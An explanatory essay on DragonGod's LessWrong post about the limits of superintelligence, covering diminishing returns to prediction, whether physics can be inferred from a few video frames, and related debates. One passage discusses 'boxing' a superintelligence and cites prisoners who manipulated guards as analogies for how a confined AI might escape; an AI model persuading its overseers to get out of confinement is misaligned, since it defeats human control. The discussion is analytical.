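# DragonGod's "I No Longer Believe Intelligence to Be Magical" and the limits of superintelligence

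## What the post claims and what it means by "magical"

*I No Longer Believe Intelligence to Be "Magical"* is a short essay on the limits of superintelligence, posted on the website LessWrong on 10 June 2022 by a writer using the name DragonGod. A superintelligence, which DragonGod calls "strongly superhuman intelligence", is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some people who worry about such a mind believe it could do almost anything the laws of nature allow. DragonGod once believed something similar, and the essay explains why that changed. The main reason was a suspicion that each further gain in intelligence would add less to a mind's power over the world than the one before.

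LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning, philosophy and AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is best known for warning that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and his essays shaped how the forum's early readers thought about the subject. DragonGod read the site heavily in 2017. According to the profile there, DragonGod is a master's student in theoretical computer science at a British university and an "aspiring alignment theorist". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend. DragonGod also writes in the profile that theories of intelligence should stay close to real intelligent systems, because "we cannot develop adequate theory from the null string as input". The 2022 post falls short of that standard, and DragonGod more or less admitted this by calling its method "armchair style thinking".

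### From shortform to post

DragonGod began the text as a "shortform", a note on a user's personal LessWrong page, and made it a full post after it passed 1,000 words. At the top, DragonGod warns that the post was written to the standards of their Twitter account, and that publishing rough thoughts seemed better than withholding them. LessWrong's archive lists 34 comments and a modest score of 27 points from readers' votes. A post from the same day about whether AIs would pursue fixed goals scored 147.

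The post is nearly identical to the shortform, but more careful where they differ in substance. In the shortform, DragonGod no longer thought that reaching superintelligence would be as easy as letting an AI improve itself or giving it more computing power. In the post, DragonGod was only "much less confident" that it would "necessarily" be so easy. The post also exempts winner-take-all contests from its main argument and includes a correction. DragonGod had remembered Yudkowsky suggesting that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a single video frame of a falling apple, but Yudkowsky's claim was weaker. DragonGod apologised, quoted the original, and left the mistaken passage in place because commenters had already replied to it.

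### What DragonGod argues, suspects and plans to study

The post opens with that falling apple. DragonGod objected that nobody had shown that a perfect reasoner could pick out the right physical theory from one frame, even with a suitable prior (the probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data). DragonGod also doubted, more tentatively, that one frame holds enough information to do it. After the correction, DragonGod still disagreed with Yudkowsky, but more mildly.

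DragonGod generalises from this example, refusing to assume that intelligence can do "anything not explicitly forbidden by the fundamental laws" and wanting to find out what it can do. This demand for evidence would be fair even if the assumption turned out to be true. The post names physics, computer science, information theory and mathematical optimisation as fields whose laws might set limits, but it uses no theorem from any of them and calculates no bound.

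The post makes an argument about marginal returns. A marginal return is the extra output gained from one more unit of an input, such as the extra harvest from one more sack of fertiliser. Here the input is cognitive ability and the output is real-world capability, the power to bring about outcomes in the world. DragonGod measures that power by money earned, reasoning that money is the common unit of account and that its owner can turn it into most other kinds of power. The worked example is an insurer whose predictions improve in equal steps, each of which adds a tenth as much profit as the last. This is the post's only numerical argument for diminishing returns, and DragonGod presents it as a demonstration of how returns *could* fall sharply. The post lists planning, deduction, induction and forming new concepts among the other abilities that still need to be examined.

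The post leaves three questions open. The first, just described, is how much real-world capability a mind gains from more cognitive ability of every kind. The second is how much cognitive ability a developer gains from more computing resources, which for DragonGod include data, memory, bandwidth and energy as well as raw computation. The third concerns cognitive reinvestment, in which an AI uses its intelligence to produce more intelligence, either by improving its own design or by designing a successor. DragonGod expects that returns in all three cases will probably diminish "significantly or sharply" over at least part of the range, and that strongly superhuman intelligence will take "herculean effort". DragonGod is also unconvinced that there is a hardware overhang, meaning that the world already has enough computers for a newly invented AI to become superintelligent just by running on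 more of them. DragonGod calls these expectations suspicions, does not plan to rely on them, and leaves the three questions for a future master's degree and doctorate.

Some of the post's claims are better supported than others. DragonGod argues for diminishing returns to prediction, asks for proof of the rest of what people say about superintelligence, and guesses at everything else. DragonGod's follow-up, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, still relies on guesswork, with "default intuitions" and more armchair philosophy as its stated basis. Others haven't done much research on these questions either. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in July 2026, says that almost nobody is studying what very capable AI could achieve, and proposes a way to start. An analyst makes some fixed assumptions about the AI, for instance that it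 can replace any remote worker while running on a single high-end chip, and then estimates how long it would need to develop a particular technology.

### The "relevant cognitive intervals"

DragonGod expects the answer to vary with the level of ability. The post measures ability relative to humans and divides the scale into six "relevant cognitive intervals": subhuman to near-human, near-human to beginner, beginner to median professional, median professional to expert, expert to superhuman, and superhuman to strongly superhuman.

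The post does not explain why returns should differ between these intervals, but reasons are easy to find. Some tasks have a threshold. A person far below the level of a research mathematician can improve a good deal and still add nothing to an open problem, so the returns on that task begin only high in the human range. Other tasks have a ceiling. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses gains nothing by thinking harder. Plenty of ordinary work rewards every improvement from a very low level upwards. Evidence from one interval is therefore a poor guide to another. For example, the gap in earnings between a beginner and an expert does not show what a superhuman mind would gain over the expert.

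The top two intervals matter most for the risk from superintelligence, and in the follow-up DragonGod narrowed the question to returns "around and immediately beyond" the human frontier. A commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* gave a reason to doubt that returns fall off there. The commenter suggested that extra intelligence is such a burden for an animal because the brain competes with the body's other needs, and that a machine would probably not face the same trade-off. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, takes a view closer to DragonGod's. In posts from March 2026 quoted by Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimal value, so improving it is like making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher. Chollet grants that even smart individuals have not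 quite reached the optimum. Neither he nor the commenter has measured where returns flatten, so both could be right about different intervals.

### Four meanings of "magical"

People who disagree about whether intelligence is magical are often disagreeing about different things, because the word covers at least four beliefs.

The crudest sense of "magical" is that a superintelligence could break the laws of physics. Hardly anyone believes this. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a superintelligence would still need energy to change the world, and an industry full of equipment to extract it. A superintelligence might discover that humans have stated some law wrongly, but it would still be obeying the true law.

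DragonGod attacks a more serious belief, that a superintelligence could do everything physics permits. *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?*, a LessWrong post prompted by a list Yudkowsky made of what a superintelligence could and could not do, separates this belief into two parts. The first is about what is possible in principle, given unlimited time and resources. The second is about what a superintelligence would find easy if it started with modest resources, such as access to present-day human technology. A person can accept that matter could in principle be arranged in almost any way and still doubt that a clever machine could easily arrange it. DragonGod's doubt about the information in one video frame concerns possibility in principle. The argument about marginal returns concerns ease, and it leaves open whether a mind with enough time and money could still do these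 things.

Taken literally, the belief that intelligence can do whatever physics permits is false, and LessWrong's reference page on *General intelligence* contains a counterexample. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute, but recovering the text from the code is infeasible. Suppose someone picks a long random text and publishes only its hash. If the function is secure, no mind that fits inside the universe can work out the text without spying on or tricking the person who chose it, even though writing down the right answer would break no law of physics. The example does not refute DragonGod's version of the assumption, which counts the laws of computer science among the fundamental ones. It also does not show that a superintelligence would achieve little, since humans cannot reverse a secure hash either and have still sent probes to other planets.

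"Magical" can also describe the belief that a superintelligence would win any contest with humans. DragonGod does not attack this belief, and partly concedes it in an exception added to the post for winner-takes-all contests, where being slightly better at prediction may be worth a great deal. *Against intelligence* is another LessWrong post, and its author went further when defending it in the comments, arguing that intelligence works only in contests against other intelligence. Even there, the argument goes, the rules favour whoever is already established. A machine that tried to telephone everyone on earth would run into defences that exist because people have already tried it, and by the time a superintelligence arrives, the defences will be equally clever. This last step is weak because it assumes that defenders get tools as good as the attacker's, and get them as early. Anyone who fears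 that a single system might pull ahead will reject that assumption.

### Feats that only look impossible

The remaining belief is that a superintelligence could do things that look impossible to onlookers. Someone can accept this and doubt the other three, as Expertium, another LessWrong user, does in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025). Expertium was answering someone who had argued that a superintelligence could do nothing very strange because intelligence is not magic. Expertium concedes the point about physics, then lists people who already do things most others would have called impossible.

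One is Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where in the world a photograph was taken. He has identified the location of a picture of plain blue sky as Indonesia, and he can name a country after seeing an image for a tenth of a second. Another is Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. Expertium thinks his case should worry anyone who hopes to keep a superintelligence safe by "boxing" it (letting it communicate only through text).

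Commenters questioned both examples. One noted that Rainbolt's famous clips show his best moments, that he credits deliberate practice, and that dozens of players are better. Guzmán had money and connections before he went to prison, associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, and his brother ran the business while he was inside. One defence of the Guzmán example was that managing a network of people, many of them enemies, is itself a form of intelligence. A commenter made a better defence by bringing up Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary who persuaded his prison guards to put him in touch with a terrorist cell outside. Nechayev's case depends much less on money, so it is closer to what a boxed AI would have to do.

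A different objection is that these feats, though real, bring little power. Another of Expertium's examples is an artist who drew New York in detail after a short helicopter flight. One commenter observed that a camera can do the same work, and that a chess engine can stand in for a grandmaster. Having such skills, even secretly, would not make anyone "god emperor". Another commenter reported that AI systems trained on the guessing game had been far better than Rainbolt for years. Their skill at the game has not given them any visible power over anything else. This is close to DragonGod's own distinction between cognitive ability and real-world capability, since even astonishing cognitive ability can bring very little real-world capability.

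Expertium's defenders replied that an AI would have all the skills at once. One of them wrote that a person with one extreme ability is at the edge of the ordinary, but a mind that had them all and could use many in parallel would be entirely different. On this argument, anyone who denies that AI could become enormously powerful must name a human ability that it can never acquire. A commenter on DragonGod's *Why do people think humans are stupid* made a similar case, adding that such a mind could combine distant fields to achieve what no specialist in any one of them could.

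This reply is stronger than the list of feats, but it assumes without argument that one mind can combine the abilities. A sceptic under Expertium's essay asked for examples of very clever humans who had acquired several at once, and thought the argument assumed most of its conclusion. The response was that language models already have above-average knowledge of many subjects, so several extreme skills in one system would be a natural next step. How plausible that step is depends on how much of the same mental work the skills require. The *General intelligence* page describes two extremes. Driving a red car takes almost the same mental work as driving a blue one, so a system that can do one can nearly do the other, while learning to play noughts and crosses perfectly brings a system no closer to any other skill. Persuading a guard and recognising a country by its road surface probably lie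 somewhere between those extremes, and nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure where.

Another commenter pointed out that companies and states already combine thousands of specialists, and that people have learned to live with them. The reply was that an organisation cannot copy its best employee a thousand times or run that employee faster than human speed. That difference is real, but it comes from having more computers and would hold even if the copies were no cleverer than the original.

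## How much physics a few video frames can reveal

Unlike the feats on Expertium's list, the one that provoked DragonGod is imaginary. It comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky with an argument in the middle. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's. Yudkowsky allows that the machine might still favour Newton's theory, but thinks it would be directly considering Einstein's. He adds that it might even guess Einstein's theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

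DragonGod remembered the claim as involving one frame instead of three, and as reaching a conclusion instead of a candidate theory. Considering a theory is much easier than finding out that it is true. The memory had some basis, since the remark about grass does concern one frame, but even there Yudkowsky said only that the theory might be guessed.

### The message in the stars

In the story, the average human IQ is 140 and people as smart as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, and people read the changes as bits. They soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the group before it. A well-compressed message would have no such repetition, so this one must be something cruder. After 16,384 bits the pattern roughly starts again, which suggests rows of 512 groups stacked like the lines of a picture. The stars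 stop after 256 rows. The frame holds 4,194,304 bits (256 × 512 × 32) and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

Physicists then look for a world that could have produced the picture. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, researchers show brilliant students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' ideas predict the other 224. A second frame arrives ten years later and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third frame gives the physicists their first information about acceleration and forces them to revise their equations, while the fourth adds little.

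Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. But Yudkowsky decided which of the story's theories would succeed, so the argument needs support from outside the story.

### More bits than the law needs

For the argument to work, an image must contain far more bits than it takes to state a physical law, and those bits must be evidence about which law is true.

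The premise about size is sound. One of Yudkowsky's defenders later guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte of computer code, while an image contains a couple of megabytes. At best, each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so 8,000 well-chosen bits could single out one kilobyte-long theory from all the others of that length, and the frame in the story holds about 500 times that many bits.

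The premise about relevance does not follow from it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. Someone mentions having three siblings, of whom the first is male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third from that, and a million more words about the first two need not help. Probability theory makes the point exact. For two laws A and B and some data D,

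P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(D given A) / P(D given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both laws predict the same pixels, the ratio in the first square brackets is 1 and the odds do not change, however many pixels there are. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds a reasoner thinks probable. But he does not show that the pixels of a falling apple are correlated with the truth of general relativity.

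Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 pixels in three successive frames. It moved 5 pixels and then 15, so its acceleration is 15 − 5 = 10 pixels per frame squared. Three heights give only one value for the acceleration. They cannot show that it is constant, because a curve of constant acceleration passes through any three heights. Converting the value to metres per second squared requires the frame rate and the scale of the picture. The acceleration also does not reveal the apple's mass, since heavy and light apples fall alike if air resistance is negligible.

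The inverse-square law, which makes gravity four times weaker at twice the distance, is even harder to infer from the frames. An apple that falls one metre gets closer to the Earth's centre by about one part in six million, which strengthens gravity by about three parts in ten million. If the drop spans a thousand pixels, this difference shifts the apple by less than a thousandth of a pixel.

### Could a programmer make a start?

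A long exchange under DragonGod's post concerned what a frame contains besides the apple's height. One commenter thought that inferring the laws of physics from one frame "seems to be barely superhuman", and that a capable programmer with a decent computer and plenty of time could manage the first steps. The programmer would work out the file format, find a grid of cells with three values each, and guess that the grid was a flat projection of a three-dimensional space. Coloured fringes around objects would suggest that the three values measured the same thing at different frequencies. Distorted edges would reveal the shape of the lens, and sunlight might reveal the curve that describes how hot bodies glow. The commenter was unsure whether this approach would yield all of physics or only something like Newton's mechanics.

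The first person to reply called this "totally absurd" and objected that "your human priors are doing an insane amount of work here". A mind that had never seen the world would have no reason to think of projections or sunlight. The optimist answered that a patient alien could try a million ideas about what a grid might represent, including a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following lines from a viewpoint to simple shapes. Writing one takes about 35 lines of code and requires geometry rather than physics. Describing the picture as a red ball above a green plane would take fewer bits than describing it as a flat red circle with peculiar shading, so the alien would prefer the ball, and any remaining errors would point towards a better model. The optimist agreed that this was "pure Occam's Razor", the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and thought the two sides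 disagreed about how much anyone could learn by applying the rule.

Sceptics also attacked the first step, noting that video files seldom store a plain grid of pixels. Most record how each frame differs from the last, and many cameras write undocumented formats tied to their own sensors. One sceptic described a megabyte of readings from a machine. The file compresses well, so anyone can find structure in it, but nothing in it indicates whether a number is a distance or a temperature, or what its units are. Engineers decode such files by experiment, for instance by photographing a white wall and checking what the camera writes.

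A defender replied that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a decoder could try every possible width and keep the one that made adjacent pixels most alike. This part of the optimist's case has some support from research. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal how many dimensions a message has, and their sizes. The defender also pointed out that developers give images to an AI as plain pixel values to make learning easier. That solves the compression problem in practice, but it does not answer the example of the machine readings, because a table of pixel values has no label identifying them as measurements of light.

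The amount of computation the search needs is a more serious difficulty. A very compact ray tracer takes about 64 bytes. One commenter calculated that if every atom in the universe tested a program each nanosecond for 100 billion years, the search would cover programs only up to about 45 bytes long. Humans needed much less computation because they worked out ray tracers from physics, which they had learned from far more evidence than one picture. The reply was that a good mind would not search blindly. Once it had a flat grid, it would be close to the idea of a flat view of a space with depth, and it could try mathematically elegant ideas first.

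That is a fair reply, but it makes the result depend on the mind's prior. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that any such prior is itself knowledge, which evolution, a designer or earlier training had to supply. It therefore concludes that a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is impossible, and that even when data do imply a law, working it out may take too many steps. The essay doesn't prove such a limit, and one of its examples is poor. It treats finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities as hopeless, yet mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands, using methods much cleverer than trying every route. The point about priors still holds. When a LessWrong user asked the language model GPT-4 to play a superintelligence that knew no physics and was watching an apple fall, it suggested a force pulling masses "towards the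 center of the Earth", although nothing in the imagined video showed the Earth's centre.

### titotal's investigation

In April 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal read Yudkowsky as claiming that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of a superintelligence's list of theories, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. The claim is interesting only if the frames make the theory more probable. Yudkowsky might have meant only that the machine would invent the equations, but random typing could also produce them, and a reasoner that considers every possible theory has general relativity on its list before it sees the first frame.

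titotal granted that the first few frames would teach a great deal. Two views of a slightly turned apple could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. After that the gains shrink quickly, since frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Better cameras do not necessarily help either, because a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains nothing useful.

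Two falling apples would even seem to be evidence against Newton's law that masses attract each other, because they fall side by side without visibly drawing together. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton. On its own, it would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an error in converting force to acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

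The machine could explain the fall by attraction between masses only if it supposed that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lay outside the picture. titotal thought simpler explanations would win, such as the ground pulling on everything with a constant force or the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship. A commenter replied that a sensible mind would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and could infer planets from attraction without much trouble. The spaceship explanation also supports Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed room. A machine could have that idea after watching an apple fall, but it would still lack the evidence that persuaded physicists, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

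titotal had one more objection. The investigation opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites the reader to think how a machine might deduce relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### Simplicity and the ideal reasoner

Some of titotal's critics argued that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. One said that a purely Newtonian world could not support the chemistry that makes apples and grass, so their presence favours modern physics. Others added that somebody must have built the camera and shown the machine the picture, which rules out laws that never produce intelligent life. titotal answered that the computer-generated apple needed no chemistry, and that a machine could not tell whether its own world was a simulation. One critic thought this changed little, since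 the people who made the simulated apple must have got the idea from somewhere. These arguments show that a picture can be indirect evidence about physics, but nobody worked out how much they would favour relativity over its rivals.

Another critic questioned the assumption that Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's. The two predict almost the same motion at everyday scales, so a mind without other evidence would have to choose by simplicity. titotal said that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use an even simpler rule, constant acceleration. The critic replied that a law can be easy to state and hard to compute, and that Einstein's equations look short to someone who already knows the mathematics of curved space, which a superintelligence would know as well as people know ordinary geometry.

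titotal and the critic came close to agreeing. titotal accepted that relativity could be called simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light has a constant speed. A machine with three pictures would know neither. The critic agreed that relativity is more natural for someone with that background, and declined to defend the claim about three frames.

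A bolder defence was that titotal had imagined a clever human doing an exercise, when the right model was something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI relies on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to shorter ones and updates the weights as data arrive. In his story, Yudkowsky uses the same ideal as the theoretical limit on what data can reveal, and says that nothing the humans do comes close to it.

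But AIXI has to predict pixels, so besides the laws, each hypothesis must specify the camera, the planet and the apple, and how they produce the picture. One critic of the defence argued that these "bridge rules" would be much longer than the laws, so a hypothesis with clumsier physics but shorter bridge rules could rank higher. The defender guessed that a megabyte would cover the bridge rules and that a gigabyte of video might be enough, which is far more than three webcam frames. The defender also admitted to having suggested a way to analyse the question without doing the analysis.

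It is also unclear how closely a real machine could approximate AIXI, which no computer can run. titotal made a related complaint in 2024, when a forum user called Writer posted an animated version of *That Alien Message*. titotal called the story fun but "a really bad analogy for AI risk", because the humans in it have a universe's worth of computation and can do physical experiments, while an AI has only what people give it.

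### A contest to decode a file

In June 2022 a LessWrong user turned the argument in the comments on DragonGod's post into a test. *Contest: An Alien Message* cites that discussion and asks whether minds with limited computing power "really stand a chance" of doing what the story describes. Contestants received a binary file, described in a fictional backstory as a message from aliens. They had about two weeks to find a short program that would generate the file, and they could work together.

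They needed two days. A user called gjm worked out that the file was a list of numbers in the standard 64-bit format for decimals. Others spotted patterns, such as numbers followed by their negatives, and a user called harfe found the complete rule. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and the program reads along it, adding new numbers to the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, both lie between −2 and 2, the program adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves forward two places. Otherwise it adds half of a and moves forward one place. harfe's program reproduced all 2,095 numbers exactly.

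The organiser counted the result in favour of intelligence, but regretted using a standard number format and thought the puzzle too easy. A sceptic from the original thread complained that the argument there had explicitly excluded such trivial encodings. More importantly, the contest file recorded every step of the process that made it, without noise, whereas a video of an apple shows a small part of a much larger system. The solvers showed that people can find an unfamiliar rule when the data determine it, but they also knew the number format beforehand, which is the kind of head start the sceptics had been talking about.

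A harder sequel, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its creator explained that the first puzzle was easy because each number depended in a simple way on one or two earlier ones, and expected nobody to solve the sequel. A short program can evidently produce data that are very hard to trace back to it. One commenter proposed a test closer to the original dispute, in which contestants would get an ordinary image in an invented format and have to work out what it showed.

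### Models trained on orbits

Programs have recovered physical laws from data that people had prepared well. A team at Cornell built one that found conservation laws from the measured positions and velocities of moving objects. The researchers had chosen heavy objects and short recordings, so air resistance hardly mattered. The program also did not have to find the objects in a video.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a model less help. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict where each planet would go next. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics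 should have learned to predict these forces easily, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues also used a broader test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly trained the transformer on small artificial datasets consistent with Newtonian mechanics and checked whether it treated similar physical situations alike. They compared it with an idealised model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses. The transformer did badly on this test too, and they concluded that it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

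Too little data does not fully explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that a model about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, did not learn Newton's forces even when trained on 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such models divide their data). It argues that a transformer's built-in biases guide which picture of the world it learns. That fits the sceptics' claim that a learner's starting assumptions matter as much as its data.

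These results come from one kind of small model trained only on orbits, so they set no limit on larger systems, let alone an ideal reasoner. A planet's distance from its sun changes along an elliptical orbit, so its motion reveals how gravity varies with distance. The transformer missed that law, but a better reasoner could have found it from the orbits. But in three frames of a falling apple, the change in gravity with distance is too small to measure from the motion, so a better reasoner would have to find evidence for the inverse-square law elsewhere in the picture.

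## Whether better prediction buys less and less

Even a mind that drew every possible conclusion from its data might gain little power by doing so. DragonGod's argument for this concerns an insurer who sells a policy that pays $1,000,000 if some event happens. The customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. At confidence p that the event will not happen,

expected profit = $100,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

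| Confidence | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

DragonGod measures predictive accuracy as the negative logarithm of the error rate, so accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining expected payout, so it adds a tenth as much profit as the step before. Total profit cannot exceed $100,000, which is what an insurer would make if it never paid a claim.

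The arithmetic is right, but the gains shrink because confidence is measured on a logarithmic scale and profit has a ceiling. Each extra percentage point of confidence adds $10,000, whether it takes the insurer from 90% to 91% or from 98% to 99%, so returns do not diminish when measured in percentage points. The logarithmic scale has no upper limit, so gains on it must eventually shrink toward zero, as they would for any payoff that has a maximum.

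DragonGod calls the logarithmic scale "sensible" but barely defends it. The scale would be a good choice if each tenfold cut in errors took about the same effort, but nobody in the discussion showed that it does. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. He compares prediction error to human reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly and which has some connection with intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. How much the last few errors matter also depends on the task. An autopilot may be useless until it makes almost no errors, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs on a small fraction of its attempts could change the world.

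Money is easier to defend as a measure of real-world capability. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad available, because they concern something people care about directly. But the profit on a policy depends on the market as well as on the insurer's skill. If rival insurers predict equally well, competition will push the price down towards the expected payout, and customers will get most of the benefit. Money can also exaggerate small differences in ability. The greatest footballers can earn many times more than ordinary professionals, though, as Lewis points out, they are not ten times faster. The post's exception for winner-takes-all contests covers cases like this.

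### Plans with many steps

Reliability can be worth far more when a plan has many steps that must all succeed. A plan with 100 independent steps, each 90% reliable, has about a 0.003% chance of success. That chance rises to 37% if each step is 99% reliable, 90% at 99.9%, and 99% at 99.99%. The first improvement adds 37 percentage points, the second adds 54 and the third only 9. The gains eventually shrink here too, because the chance that a plan of fixed length succeeds cannot exceed 100%.

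The length of plan that someone can attempt has no such ceiling. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first failure comes on average at step 1/(1 − p), which is step 10 at 90% reliability, step 100 at 99% and step 1,000 at 99.9%. A commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* argued against DragonGod that going from 99% to 99.9% lets a planner look ten times further ahead. If the value of a plan is proportional to its length, each tenfold cut in the error rate adds ten times as much value as the last, the reverse of what happens to the insurer.

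*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can finish a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For an even chance of finishing, the task can be about 7 steps long at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays constant and that any error ruins the task.

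Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving each one a dictionary that assigned a number to every word, then feeding it words and asking it to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. The chance of an error did not stay constant, however. The models made more mistakes when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected in this way, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

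The assumption that any error is fatal is often false too. The commenter who raised the point about planning thought that people recognise everyday objects with more than 99.9% accuracy and could not function in society at 90%. Another replied that picking up the wrong item from a desk is "no big deal", because a person can put it down and take the right one. When mistakes are easy to correct, extra reliability helps much less than the formula implies.

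Task length can also overstate progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lewis gives the figures as 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to task length, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers implausible.

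### Finding new bets

The main reply under DragonGod's post was that a much smarter agent would find new bets, on which its confidence had risen from 50% to 99%, and new things to do with matter, rather than squeeze "extra pennies out of existing bets".

Even within insurance, whether returns diminish depends on how many more customers would buy at each lower price. The insurer breaks even on a policy priced at $10,000 at 99% confidence, and on one priced at $1,000 at 99.9%, so each step lets it serve people who would not pay the old price. Suppose one customer will pay $100,000, ten will pay $10,000 and a hundred will pay $1,000, and the insurer charges each of them the most they will pay. Its total profit is then $90,000 at 99%, $189,000 at 99.9% and $288,900 at 99.99%. Each step adds between $90,000 and $100,000, so returns do not diminish. With only one customer at each price, the totals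 are $90,000, $108,000 and $110,700, and the gains shrink quickly.

DragonGod replied that the example was only meant to show returns within a single domain. An agent that got better at predicting one kind of thing would not necessarily get better at predicting others, and DragonGod asked whether any theory or experiment suggested that it would. DragonGod could offer only Gato, a Google DeepMind system trained on many different tasks, and was unsure which side it supported.

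In a separate question on LessWrong, DragonGod had asked how one could earn the same amount from each equal step in accuracy, and how often the real world allows this. A user called tailcalled agreed that returns on any single question fall off exponentially, but thought it was a mistake to focus on single questions. While accuracy on one question goes from 99.9% to 99.99%, accuracy on a harder one might go from 0.1% to 10%. Some applications, such as self-driving cars, need extreme reliability, but tailcalled thought that what usually matters is whether there are many questions the agent still gets wrong.

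Another user, JBlack, added that moving a question from 1% to 99% is extremely valuable in almost any situation where one outcome is much better than the other. Measured in odds, that improvement is about as large as the one from 99% to 99.9999%. DragonGod objected that JBlack was not engaging with the question, and that an argument against diminishing returns would have to show that going from 99.99% to 99.9999% is worth as much as going from 99% to 99.99%. JBlack replied that the original question was about cognitive performance in general, and that any mind, however capable, will find far more things hard to predict than easy.

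DragonGod was right about the narrow question, since JBlack had not described a bet that pays equally at every step. But this has little bearing on real-world capability, because an agent need not keep making the same bet. DragonGod later moved some way towards the critics, observing in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* that returns seem to grow as accuracy rises from 6.25% through 12.5% and 25% to 50%, then shrink as it rises further to 75% and 87.5%. The post mistakenly treats all of these as equal steps of one bit. The first series doubles the success rate at each step and the second halves the error rate, and on the original scale the rise from 6.25% to 12.5% is only about a tenth of a bit.

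### Easy questions and hard ones

tailcalled's argument comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score tests. In its simplest form, a person of ability X answers a question of difficulty Y correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(Y − X)).

The chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. It is 50% for a person whose ability matches the question's difficulty, 27% for someone one unit below it, and 88% for someone two units above it. An improvement therefore makes little difference on questions that are already easy or still far too hard, and most of the gain comes from those in between. For example, a person who moves from half a unit below a question's difficulty to half a unit above it goes from a 38% chance to 62%.

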